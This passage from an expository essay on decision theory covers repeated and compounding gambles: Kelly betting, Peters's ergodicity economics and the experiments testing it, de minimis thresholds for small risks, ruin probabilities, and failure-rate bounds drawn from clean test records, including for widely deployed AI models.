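| Rule that survives Piccione and Rubinstein's revision | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| Original rule revised at the junction | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Another approach keeps causal decision theory but changes the agent's beliefs about where she is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor who simulates her. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both.

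Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs make the best policy acceptable to a causal theorist whenever the rest of the world depends smoothly on her policy. If the dependence has jumps, no reasonable beliefs will always make the best policy acceptable. As with the driver, a policy can also be acceptable without being the best.

None of this affects Samuelson's colleague, who can count his tosses and whose rule doesn't influence the coin. In his position, an updateless expected-utility maximiser would accept and refuse the same tosses as an ordinary one who works backward from the last toss.

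### Risk aversion among many similar agents

Thoma's long-run argument relies on repeated choices within one person's life. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) instead treats other people's choices as the repetitions. He argues that an evidential decision theorist must in practice be risk-neutral about moral value, even if she accepts a theory that permits risk aversion.

Very many agents resemble her and face similar moral choices. When she chooses the risky option, she learns that more of them probably do the same. Under evidential decision theory, she should take this into account, even though she doesn't cause their choices. Benefits to distant strangers also matter morally, so she should in effect compare many repetitions of the risky option with many repetitions of the safe one. As in Thoma's argument, enough repetitions favour the option with the higher expected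 value.

In one of Wilkinson's examples, someone can save one life for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. The gamble saves 1.03 lives on average, but a cautious person may well prefer the certain rescue. Wilkinson states that after a thousand repetitions the gamble is better both for someone whose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved and for someone who follows Buchak's rule with squared weights. This is right for the square-root utility, but with squared weights the gamble becomes better only after about 16,500 repetitions. Its advantage is only 0.027 lives per repetition, which adds up too slowly to outweigh the spread in outcomes any sooner under that rule.

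Wilkinson accepts that no finite number of similar agents is enough for every cautious theory. For someone with constant absolute risk aversion, for example, repeating a choice never changes which option is better. His main argument therefore assumes an infinite universe with infinitely many agents like the one choosing. Several leading cosmological theories predict that the universe is infinite.

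Infinite totals are hard to compare, so one approach is to add up the value within a region around some point and let the region grow. One outcome is better than another if its total eventually stays higher, whatever the starting point. By the law of large numbers, the option with the higher expected value will then produce the better outcome with probability 1. Even a very cautious decision theory should recommend an option that is certain to turn out better.

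Agents who tend to choose the opposite of what she chooses would weaken the argument, and enough of them would reverse it. Wilkinson replies that she has met many people who resemble her and has no reason to think her surroundings are unusual, so she should expect such agents to be a minority. This assumption is plausible, but it concerns places nobody has observed. The argument also needs the results of the gambles to be independent enough of each other.

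Wilkinson's method doesn't settle every case, either. He opens with a choice between saving one person for certain and a 1 in 37 chance of saving 37, which have the same expected value. With infinitely many repetitions, the option that has saved more people so far keeps changing, and his method ranks neither outcome above the other.

A causal decision theorist can ignore the argument, because her choice doesn't affect what distant agents choose. The argument also has little force for someone deciding about her own money, since strangers' winnings don't make her richer. Wilkinson acknowledges that anyone who finds caution about saving lives clearly reasonable can treat the conclusion as a reason to reject evidential decision theory.

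### Estimating many quantities together

Similar agents matter to Wilkinson's chooser because her act is evidence about their acts. In statistics, data from one problem can help solve separate problems. In 1951 Herbert Robbins described what he called a compound decision problem, in which someone makes many decisions of the same form and wants to keep the total error low.

In Robbins's example, each of many unknown quantities is either +1 or −1. The statistician observes each one once, with random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and must guess its sign. For a single quantity, the natural rule is to guess +1 if the observation is positive, which is wrong 16% of the time. But the statistician can use the average of all the observations to estimate roughly what share of the quantities are +1. If 90% are, guessing +1 unless the observation is below about −1.1 lowers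 the error rate to 7%. Robbins stressed that the quantities needn't be related, so one could concern a butterfly in Ecuador and another an oyster in Maryland.

Charles Stein found a similar result for estimates in 1956. If someone measures three or more quantities with independent, normally distributed errors of the same known variance, they can estimate them with a lower expected total squared error than by taking each measurement at face value, whatever the true values are. In 1961 he and Willard James gave a simple formula for doing this, which pulls all the measurements toward a common point.

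Bradley Efron and Carl Morris applied a version of it to baseball in 1975. They took the batting averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and used them to predict each player's average for the rest of it. The formula, which needs at least four players when the common point is their own average, is

estimate = group average + c × (player's average − group average)

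c = 1 − (k − 3)σ²/S

Here k is the number of players, σ² is the variance that chance alone would produce in one player's average, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the players' averages and the group average. With k = 18, σ² = 0.00433 and S = 0.0824, c is about 0.21. Most of the early differences between players were probably luck, so each player's estimate is only about a fifth as far from the group average of .265 as his early average was.

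| Player | First 45 at-bats | Joint estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| Jay Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .222 |
| Ellie Rodriguez | .222 | .256 | .226 |
| Thurman Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |

The joint estimates were closer for 16 of the 18 players, and the separate estimates had about 3.5 times as much total squared error. Rodriguez was one of the two exceptions. Stein's guarantee covers only the total error, so the joint estimate for a particular player can be less accurate than the separate one, especially if that player is unusual.

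The gain comes from the information in the other players' records, since a mistake about Clemente doesn't make a mistake about Munson any worse. Someone who maximises expected utility can still estimate each player's ability separately, provided she uses all 18 records each time. If she were already sure how batting ability varies and thought the players' abilities independent, she would learn nothing new about a player from the other 17 records. She still wouldn't use his average over 45 at-bats as her estimate, because she would combine it with what she already believed about batters.

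## Gains and losses that compound

In most of the repeated gambles discussed so far, including Samuelson's toss, each result adds to a total or subtracts from it. Investment returns and the spread of infections compound instead, so each result multiplies what the earlier ones left.

The standard example is a bet on a fair coin that raises a person's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. If she starts with $100, she has 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 60 = $105 on average after one round. The rounds are independent, so her mean wealth grows by 5% a round.

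Her wealth typically shrinks, however. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If she gets equal numbers of each, she loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5.1% a round, since √0.9 is about 0.949.

| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of finishing behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 62% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 86% |
| 1,000 | $1.5 × 10²³ | almost nothing | 99.99% |

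Repetition made a net loss on Samuelson's bet very unlikely, but here it raises the chance of one to 86% after a hundred rounds. The mean is still 131 times the starting amount because a few very lucky runs produce enormous gains. About half of the mean comes from runs with at least 72 heads in 100, which have a chance of about 1 in 159,000.

Jason Collins, who writes a blog on behavioural economics, simulated 10,000 people who each played 100 rounds. Their average final wealth was $16,697, but one person held 70% of all the money. That person flipped 71 heads, and only about 15% of such simulations would include anyone so lucky. When Collins continued to 1,000 rounds, average wealth fell to $24. Expected wealth after 1,000 rounds was enormous, but it came from outcomes so rare that 10,000 people had practically no chance of producing one.

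### The Kelly rule

The gamble is much more attractive to someone who can choose how much to stake. Suppose she stakes a share f of her wealth in each round. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the logarithm of her wealth adds up from round to round even though her wealth doesn't. The law of large numbers therefore applies to it. *maximizing log wealth* credits this observation to John Kelly, who published it in 1956. In the long run, her wealth will almost certainly grow at a rate close to the average logarithm of one round's multiplier:

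g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

Kelly's rule is to choose the stake that makes this rate as high as possible. At the best stake, a small change in f makes no difference, so

0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f)

which gives f = 0.25. If she stakes a quarter of her wealth, heads raises it by 12.5% and tails cuts it by 10%. The typical growth factor is √(1.125 × 0.9), or about 0.6% a round. More generally, for a bet that gains a fraction b of the stake with probability p and loses a fraction a with probability q, the rule is f = p/a − q/b.

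| Share staked | Typical growth per round | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | $165 | $149 | 82% |
| 25% | 0.6% | $346 | $186 | 69% |
| 50% | 0% | $1,181 | $100 | 46% |
| 100% | −5.1% | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

The mean keeps rising as the stake increases to 100%, while the median peaks at a stake of 25%. Anyone who regularly stakes more than half her wealth will typically lose money, even though the odds are in her favour.

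The main result in favour of Kelly's rule, as Ross describes it, is that with probability one it eventually outperforms any significantly different choice. Suppose two people bet on the same coin, one with Kelly's stake and the other with a stake that has a lower growth rate. Over many rounds, the gap between the logarithms of their wealth grows on average by the difference between the two growth rates each round. The Kelly bettor's wealth therefore eventually exceeds any given multiple of the other's and stays above it.

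A Kelly bettor can take a long time to pull ahead of someone who stakes 10%. The Kelly bettor is ahead in about 62% of cases after a hundred rounds, 85% after a thousand, and more than 99.9% after around 10,000.

### Samuelson's objection

Some advocates of Kelly's rule concluded that any other choice would be irrational. Ross points out that this would make every other utility function irrational too, since the rule amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Samuelson objected in 1971 that near-certainty of finishing ahead is too weak a reason to call every other choice irrational. In a 1979 paper written almost entirely in words of one syllable, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted as Samuelson 2011), he conceded that the Kelly bettor will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

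A person whose utility is the square root of her wealth shows why he could concede this and still reject the rule. Her best stake is 50%, at which her typical wealth doesn't grow at all. After a hundred rounds, she has less money than a Kelly bettor in 69% of cases. But she values a hundred rounds at her own stake as much as a certain $346, and a hundred rounds at Kelly's stake only as much as a certain $254. After a thousand rounds she is behind in 96% of cases, but the equivalent certain amounts are about $25 million and $1.1 million. More rounds make her more likely to end up behind the Kelly bettor, but they also give her more reason to prefer her own stake, because the gains in the remaining cases grow so large.

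Her best stake is the same for one round as for a thousand, as it is for anyone with constant relative risk aversion γ. Because the rounds are independent, the expected value of her wealth raised to the power 1 − γ is a product of identical factors, one per round, so the stake that is best for one factor is best for the whole product. The square-root chooser has a γ of 0.5, and someone with a γ of 2 would always stake about 12.5% of their wealth. With compounding gambles, a verdict on one round therefore holds for the whole series if relative risk aversion is constant, just as it does with additive gambles if absolute risk aversion is constant. Kelly's rule is the case where γ is 1.

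Samuelson's objection seems right against the claim that rationality requires Kelly's rule. As with his million-dollar bet, being likely to finish ahead isn't enough. The Kelly bettor's advantage becomes certain only over infinitely many rounds, which nobody can play. But if someone doesn't know her own γ but knows she wants to avoid a typical decline, she can still use the rule to reject any stake above 50%.

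### Averages over time and averages over outcomes

The physicist Ole Peters draws a more radical conclusion from the same coin game in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019). He argues that many puzzles in economics disappear once economists ask whether a quantity is ergodic, meaning that its average over all possible outcomes at one time equals its average along a single history over a long time. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, since its average over outcomes grows by 5% a round while wealth along a single history shrinks by about 5%.

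A person lives through one history, so Peters thinks she should care about the average over time. The average over outcomes would matter to her only if she could pool her winnings with people who tossed other coins. If three people split their combined wealth equally after each round, their typical growth rate rises from −5.1% to +1.6%, and it approaches 5% as more people join.

Peters proposes that, instead of utility, people maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. When gains and losses add up, they should value every dollar equally, and when results compound, they should maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Peters suggests that differences in caution may then come mostly from people's circumstances.

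Quiggin (2020), in *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, writes that expected utility starts with preferences over uncertainty at a point in time, while Peters starts with how things evolve. Other economists were harsher. Toda (2023) complains that Peters never defines the problem he is solving, notes that growth-rate maximisation is much older than Peters's work, and calls the programme pseudoscience, partly because it produces few testable implications.

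*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) is the most detailed reply to Peters. Peters had argued that expected utility theory tacitly assumes that wealth is ergodic, as though people could share their winnings with copies of themselves in parallel universes. Doctor and colleagues answer that the theory ranks probability distributions and makes no assumption about processes over time, so it applies to a decision that one person makes once, even though nobody has to receive the average. They are right, since someone with $100 and logarithmic utility would turn down a single all-or-nothing round of the coin game, whether or not it would be repeated. Like Thalos's objection from the short run, Peters's criticism works against maximizing expected money rather than expected utility.

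Doctor and colleagues also give a counterexample to using growth rates as a guide. In it, a person with $10,000 chooses between two processes that last three rounds.

- Process A multiplies her wealth by 1/1,000 each round, with certainty. She ends up with a thousandth of a cent.
- Process B multiplies her wealth by 10 each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. With probability 0.9997 she ends up with $10 million.

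Measured in powers of ten, the average growth rate is −3 per round for A and about −19 for B, so a growth-rate maximiser picks A, but almost everyone would pick B. Peters could answer that the growth rate describes long histories, and that B would usually stay ahead for thousands of rounds before the disaster struck. But then he needs a rule for how long a history must be before its growth rate should guide a choice. Thalos had the same difficulty saying how closely a sample must match the odds. The example is equally awkward for anyone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, even over three rounds.

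Doctor and colleagues add that people don't live to maximise their final wealth. They spend along the way, want to avoid large temporary drops in income and need more while raising children. A single growth rate can't capture this, and outcomes that aren't quantities have no growth rate to maximise.

### Experiments that changed how wealth grows

Under compounding, a growth-rate maximiser and someone with logarithmic utility make the same choices. Collins, in *risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, asks how anyone could tell them apart, and turns to gambles that add up. There the growth-rate maximiser becomes indifferent to risk, while the other person's utility function stays the same. (If so, Peters's theory doesn't explain why Samuelson's colleague refused his single toss, which was additive and had a positive mean.)

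In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) compared how 18 people in Copenhagen gambled when changes to their money were additive and when they were multiplicative. On each of two days, a participant started with 1,000 kroner, about $155, and watched abstract images change that sum. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed amount, and on the other it multiplied the sum by a fixed factor. The participant then made 312 choices between two gambles. Each gamble was a pair of images, with an equal chance of getting either image's effect. The researchers hid the results and, at the end of the day, applied ten randomly selected gambles from those the participant had chosen.

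They estimated γ for each participant on each day. Peters's theory predicts 0 for additive gambles and 1 for compounding ones. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, respectively. The average increase was 1.001, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17. All 18 participants became more cautious when the gambles compounded.

A simpler count gives weaker support. In 25 of the choices each day, the best gamble under linear utility differed from the best under logarithmic utility. Participants chose the logarithmic option 72% of the time when results compounded, as predicted. With additive gambles they chose it 49% of the time, although a growth-rate maximiser would never choose it.

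Doctor and colleagues criticised an early version of the experiment. The compounding gambles were harder to work out, so people may have been cautious because they were unsure of the odds. The researchers had also capped the payouts, so neither process was purely additive or multiplicative. The version of prospect theory they tested left out probability weighting, which matters even when every chance is 50%. Someone who gives the better outcome of a coin toss less than half the weight will prefer an even chance of 60 or 40 to an even chance of 90 or 10, even if her utility function is linear. But the same weighting would apply on both days, so it doesn't obviously explain why people's choices changed.

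Two other experiments are less direct. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues asked people to choose between bets with or without time pressure. People under time pressure were more likely to pick the bet with the higher growth rate when results compounded, but time pressure made no difference with additive bets. Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey let people choose their own stakes in a compounding game for which the stake under Kelly's rule is 20%. Stakes averaged about 15% but varied widely, and the experiment had no additive game for comparison.

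Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters, repeated Meder's experiment in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026), with a larger group and a plan registered in advance. They recruited 68 people with no training in quantitative subjects and analysed 58, having excluded most of the other ten for failing to learn the images. This time the participants saw their wealth at every step, each of the 160 choices per session changed it immediately, and the final payment was proportional to that wealth.

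| | Meder and colleagues | Skjold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 18 | 58 |
| Choices per session | 312 | 160 |
| Estimated γ, additive | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Estimated γ, compounding | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Participants more cautious when results compounded | all | all |

People who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44, but changing the game had a much larger effect than these personal differences. Toda's complaint that the theory has few testable implications seems weaker now that a prediction with no adjustable parameters has been nearly right twice.

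It is less clear that expected utility failed. Skjold and colleagues compared Peters's theory with a model in which each person applies one fixed γ to her current points, one choice at a time. Doctor and colleagues had already objected to using such a model for the earlier experiment, because only the final sum mattered to the participants. Their objection relies on the distinction between scoring an act and scoring a policy, which can greatly change the estimates.

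Suppose someone has 1,000 points and always maximises the expected logarithm of her final total. When results compound, she shows a γ of 1 in every choice because later rounds multiply whatever she has. When results add up and she expects another 9,000 points from later rounds, she treats a small gamble as someone with 10,000 points would. A researcher who looks only at her current 1,000 will then estimate a γ of about 0.1. The same utility function would therefore have produced nearly the observed pattern in both cases.

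The 9,000 is only an illustration, and the researchers intervened to keep wealth within limits. They also found the same shift in both halves of the session, whereas this person should become more cautious about additive gambles as the rounds run out. The explanation works less well for Meder's participants, who knew that only ten gambles would count. Still, to test expected utility fairly, researchers would have to work out what it recommends for the whole session. Price and Connaughton (2023) simulated choosers with known preferences and found that the difficulty of inferring those preferences from a finite run depends on the gambles and the number of rounds.

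The results also fit Peters's theory poorly. The 2026 experiment paid participants about $75 on average. That is little compared with everything else a person owns and will earn, so someone who wants her actual wealth to grow as fast as possible should have been almost indifferent to risk in both sessions. The participants instead behaved as though their points were all they had, which is narrow bracketing. Meder and colleagues accept that their finding concerns wealth inside the game and make no claim about decisions outside it.

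### Outcomes that almost nobody reaches

Scoring the policy instead of the single choice changed the answer for many of the additive gambles, but it doesn't help someone who values every dollar equally and faces the compounding coin. Staking everything each round gives her the highest expected wealth after any number of rounds, including one. Yet if the rounds never ended, this policy would take her wealth to zero with probability one.

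Her calculation is correct, but the high average comes from lucky runs that almost nobody gets. Whether she should stake everything depends on how much she values a fortune she will probably never see. Logarithmic utility gives that fortune little weight, while linear utility counts every dollar of it. She can use the growth rate to predict what will typically happen under each policy, but not to decide how much to care about the exceptions.

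## Rare catastrophes that recur

A rare catastrophe can dominate a policy's expected value, just as rare lucky runs dominate the compounding coin's. But the catastrophe also becomes likely if the policy is repeated often enough.

Suppose each instance has a small chance p of causing a catastrophe, whatever happens in the others. One instance passes safely with probability 1 − p, and N in a row pass safely with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

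1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−Np), so the result depends on how N compares with 1/p. The table uses a p of one in a million.

| Instances | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Expected number | Expected number after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 | 0.37 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 | 9 |

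Someone who scores each instance separately doesn't necessarily miss any of this. Suppose each use of a machine earns $2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 million of damage. One use is worth 2 − 1 = $1 on average, and a million uses are worth $1 million. If the damage were $3 million, one use would be worth −$1 and a million uses −$1 million. When harms simply add up, the expected harm of N instances is N times the expected harm of one, so the verdict is the same for the single use and for the policy. For someone who counts harm in proportion to its size, the 63% is no extra reason to stop. (Common causes would change the 63%, but not the expected number.)

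Evaluating choices one at a time can give a different verdict from evaluating them together if harm grows faster than the number of catastrophes. Suppose a fire service can deal with one fire a night, and any further fire destroys a house. If only one household burns candles, it puts no house at risk. If a million households do so, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fire each night, the fires destroy an average of 0.37 houses a night. Scoring each household as if it were the only one burning candles, then adding up the scores, would give an expected loss of zero.

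### Ignoring small probabilities

Single-choice evaluation also goes wrong if it rounds small probabilities down to zero. A driver who ignores the small chance of a crash on every trip never has a reason to wear a seat belt. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats seat belts as a way of reducing the overall risk of driving. Someone who maximises expected utility can also decide to wear a belt by considering each trip separately, because the effort of fastening it is small too.

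Rounding down has serious defenders, however. Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, proposed it in 1714 to put a sensible price on the St. Petersburg game. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) recommends it whatever utilities are at stake. Risk analysts call a related rule the de minimis principle. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) reports the thresholds below. The last column shows how many independent risks, each exactly at the threshold, add up to a 1% chance of catastrophe.

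| Proposed by | Threshold | Basis | Risks needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a 56-year-old man dies in a day | about 100 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Difference in that chance between men of 47 and 37 | about 1,450 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Personal, within reason | about 20 trillion |

Kosonen opens with a dialogue that shows why someone might want such a rule. Satan offers Pascal a gamble that will give everyone on Earth fifty years of agony if it fails, and he repeats the offer every fifty years, about 20 million times. The chance of ever winning is tiny, but the prize is so large that accepting has the higher expected utility. Pascal keeps accepting, and almost certainly condemns humanity to a billion years of agony. The usual appeal to the long run fails here because 20 million plays are far too few to make a win likely.

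It is hard to find a threshold that excludes such long shots without also excluding ordinary recurring risks. Buffon's 56-year-old ignores his chance of dying today, but if he faces it every day, he has a 3.6% chance of dying within a year. Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion avoids this problem, because a person who ran a risk of that size every second would need more than 600,000 years to reach a total risk of 1%. But it excludes very few long shots. Kosonen points out that if utility has no upper limit, then for any finite good, a chance of about that size of winning a large enough prize can be better than getting the good for certain.

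Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that no single probability threshold for ignoring risks could work, because it matters how many people bear the risk. A hundred people might reasonably ignore a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of death. In a world of 10²⁰ people, a lifetime risk of one in a trillion would kill about 100 million. So the threshold has to depend on a context that someone must choose.

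Suppose a new chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of death. The chance that anyone dies is 0.1% in a town of 1,000 people and 99.995% in a country of ten million. If each town considers only its own 0.1% risk and decides to ignore it, someone in the country will almost certainly die.

Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the threshold would have to apply to the whole population over time. A regulator would then also have to predict who will be exposed in future and which other chemicals will come into use, so the de minimis principle would no longer save her effort, which was one of its main attractions. If she may instead choose the level at which the threshold applies, her choice can determine the answer. Aven and Seif replied that the principle is still a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis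 principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) dispute this defence.

A rough upper limit on the number of instances would ease the practical difficulty. If a regulator wants to ignore only total risks below 1 in 10,000, and expects no more than a million instances, she can divide the first figure by the second and ignore a risk in a single instance only if it is below 1 in 10 billion. This threshold is safe even if the risks are related, since the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The method doesn't help when nobody can estimate an upper limit on the number of instances.

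Rounding small probabilities to zero has faults even in a single choice. In Lundgren and Stefánsson's example, two paints for a playground are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. A rule that treats this risk as zero ranks the paints equally, though one is plainly better. Kosonen describes versions that use neglected risks to break ties, but these would still rank the dangerous paint higher if it were a cent cheaper, however much harm it might do. Barrington (2022) adds in *Deontological decision theory* that excluding a possibility affects every choice where it matters. For instance, a homeowner who treats fire as impossible has no reason to pay anything for fire insurance.

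The simplest rules for ignoring small probabilities depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays K dollars, where K is a whole number drawn at random from −1 up to some very large limit. Each payout is improbable enough to ignore, but the game is clearly worth playing. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, describe a fix called tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end whose combined probability doesn't exceed a set threshold, except to break ties.

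They don't think the repair succeeds, because its evaluations change so abruptly at the threshold. A risk just below the threshold that 10⁸⁰ people will suffer for a year counts as no worse than a very slightly larger risk, just above the threshold, that one person will suffer for an hour.

### Which risks count together

In reply to the problem of accumulation, Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith hold, as Kosonen reports, that a person should judge relevantly similar choices together and stop ignoring a possibility once its total probability is above the threshold. The driver would then consider all her trips at once and wear her seat belt.

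This reply assumes that she can commit herself to her later choices, so Stefánsson's argument about time-slices, each of whom controls only one choice, would be a problem for it. The abrupt change at the threshold also reappears as the number of instances grows. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and each instance has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 billion of damage. Each instance adds about $1,000 of expected damage. Under the rule, however, the expected damage from a hundred instances is zero, and the 101st appears to add about $101,000.

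Judging a whole plan can even hide a risk that would be obvious in a single choice. Suppose someone with the same threshold is planning for an event with a 1.99 in 10,000 chance of happening. If it happens, she can do nothing or take a gamble with a 49% chance of disaster and a 51% chance of a trivial gain. Within the plan, she ignores the disaster because its chance is 0.98 in 10,000, but counts the gain because its chance is 1.01 in 10,000. Under her rule, she should plan to take the gamble. Kosonen, who constructs a case like this, considers the choice irrational, which seems right.

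Another difficulty is that the similar choices may belong to different people. In Kosonen's example, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person enjoys a moment of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, so by this rule the shot is good for everyone, even though the bullet will very probably hit somebody.

Small chances of doing good add up in the same way. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence stations stops it. If a million stations each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of success, at least one would succeed with probability 99.995%. But nobody will try if each operator ignores so small a chance to avoid the minor burden of trying.

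The operators could avoid this by asking whether they together have a good enough chance. But Kosonen finds no clear rule for who belongs in the group. It might include future generations, animals or intelligent aliens, and it's unclear whether their choices must involve the same asteroid or merely similar odds. Members of a small group are still open to the same failure in their dealings with outsiders. Making the group very large may mean that nobody should ever ignore a small probability, and it makes what one operator should do depend on whether people in distant galaxies face similar choices.

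Martin Smith tried to avoid the problem by replacing probability with abnormality. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2023) discusses his example of a house that may contain either of two types of asbestos, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000. If the owner may ignore risks below 1 in 15,000, they may ignore each type separately, but not the 1 in 10,000 chance that the house contains at least one type. Smith suggests ignoring outcomes that are abnormal enough, where an abnormal outcome is one that would need a special explanation. The presence of at least one type is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so the answer no longer depends on how the owner divides up the risk.

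But this account makes matters worse for recurring risks, because it lets people ignore a million equally abnormal accidents as easily as one, even if there is a 63% chance that at least one will happen. Lundgren and Stefánsson similarly object that the theory lets people ignore likely deaths when the cause is abnormal. They also give the example of radon, a radioactive gas whose most extreme concentrations are both the most abnormal and the most dangerous.

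### Catastrophes that end the series

A catastrophe may also prevent any further instances of the decision. Suppose a courier earns $100 a day on her usual route. A short cut would earn her $101, but each day she takes it, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrecking her van, in which case she earns nothing that day or afterwards. If she considers only today's earnings, the short cut is worth 0.999 × $101 ≈ $100.90, so she takes it.

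Over 1,000 working days, the usual route earns her $100,000. Always taking the short cut earns about $63,800 on average, because she will probably lose the van before the end. If she works backward from the last day and counts the future earnings she would lose in a crash, she should take the short cut only on the final nine days, when little future income is at risk.

Ruin theory, which the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg founded in 1903, deals with more gradual ruin. It calculates how likely an insurer's reserves are ever to run out as premiums come in and claims go out. The same method works for Samuelson's toss. Suppose a person keeps playing indefinitely unless her money runs out. Let q be the chance that she will ever be $100 poorer than she is now.

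Half the time this happens on the next toss. Otherwise she is $200 up, and her wealth must fall by $100 three times to reach the same level. Each fall has the same chance q, and she can't skip a level because every loss is exactly $100. Therefore

q = ½ + ½q³

which rearranges to (q − 1)(q² + q − 1) = 0. The possible answers are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. To see which is right, consider the chance that the fall happens within a fixed number of tosses. For one toss it is 0.5. It rises as the number of tosses increases, but it can't pass 0.618, because putting any value up to 0.618 into the right-hand side gives a result no higher than 0.618.

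To go broke from $1,000, she must fall by $100 ten times, which has a chance of 0.618¹⁰, or about 0.8%.

| Starting wealth | Chance of ever reaching zero |
|---|---|
| $100 | 62% |
| $200 | 38% |
| $500 | 9% |
| $1,000 | 0.8% |
| $2,000 | 0.007% |

For starting wealth x, the chance of ever going broke is e^(−0.00481x). The coefficient 0.00481 is also the break-even level of risk aversion for someone with exponential utility. Most of the danger comes early. A player with $100 has an even chance of going broke on the first toss, but if she wins it, her chance of ever going broke falls to 24%. With $1,000, she has a better than 99% chance of never going broke, because the odds favour her and her reserve tends to grow. If she were equally likely to win or lose $100 on each toss, she would eventually go broke whatever she started with.

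The courier builds up no reserve as she goes, so tomorrow's short cut is just as dangerous however many days she has driven safely. If a catastrophe has a fixed chance p in every instance, no matter how small, it will eventually happen with probability 1, after an average of 1/p instances. In an endless series, catastrophe can be avoided forever only if the risk falls quickly enough. If the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves each time, the total chance of catastrophe is less than 1 in 500.

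Kosonen describes the philosopher Toby Ord's model of human extinction, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of being the last. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, because a century counts only if humanity survives it. If the risk is one in six, the future is worth 5v. Halving the risk for this century alone raises that value to 5.5v, while halving the risk for every century raises the value to 11v.

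If later generations also halve their risk, halving this century's risk is worth v instead of v/2. The value of a precaution taken now therefore depends on what people do later, which makes these decisions networked in Thalos's sense.

### What a clean record shows

All these calculations need a value for p, and for rare catastrophes people often have little to go on except that none has happened yet. If the chance of failure is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often take as an upper bound the value of p at which so clean a record would have a probability of only 5%:

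(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000. This is a 95% bound in the sense that any higher rate would have produced a failure at least 95% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what people knew before the trials.

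At that upper bound, the next thousand trials have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. So even after a clean record, failure may still be likely over another period of the same length. A less pessimistic calculation starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, as Pierre-Simon Laplace did. After n clean trials, it gives roughly even odds that the next n will be clean too.

The gap widens when the policy will run much more often than anyone has tested it, as when developers release an AI model to millions of users. Ten thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures in a million uses. A tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate below one in a million.

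Anyone who uses a threshold also faces this problem. Showing from the record alone that a risk is below Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 would take about 434,000 trials without a catastrophe. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence usually can't settle the probabilities of very unlikely outcomes, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round them to zero. The paper is right about the evidence, and rounding may do little harm when a decision is made only once. But if a policy will run a million times, a record that can't distinguish zero from 3 in 10,000 is a poor reason to treat the risk as zero.

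### Losses whose average does not settle

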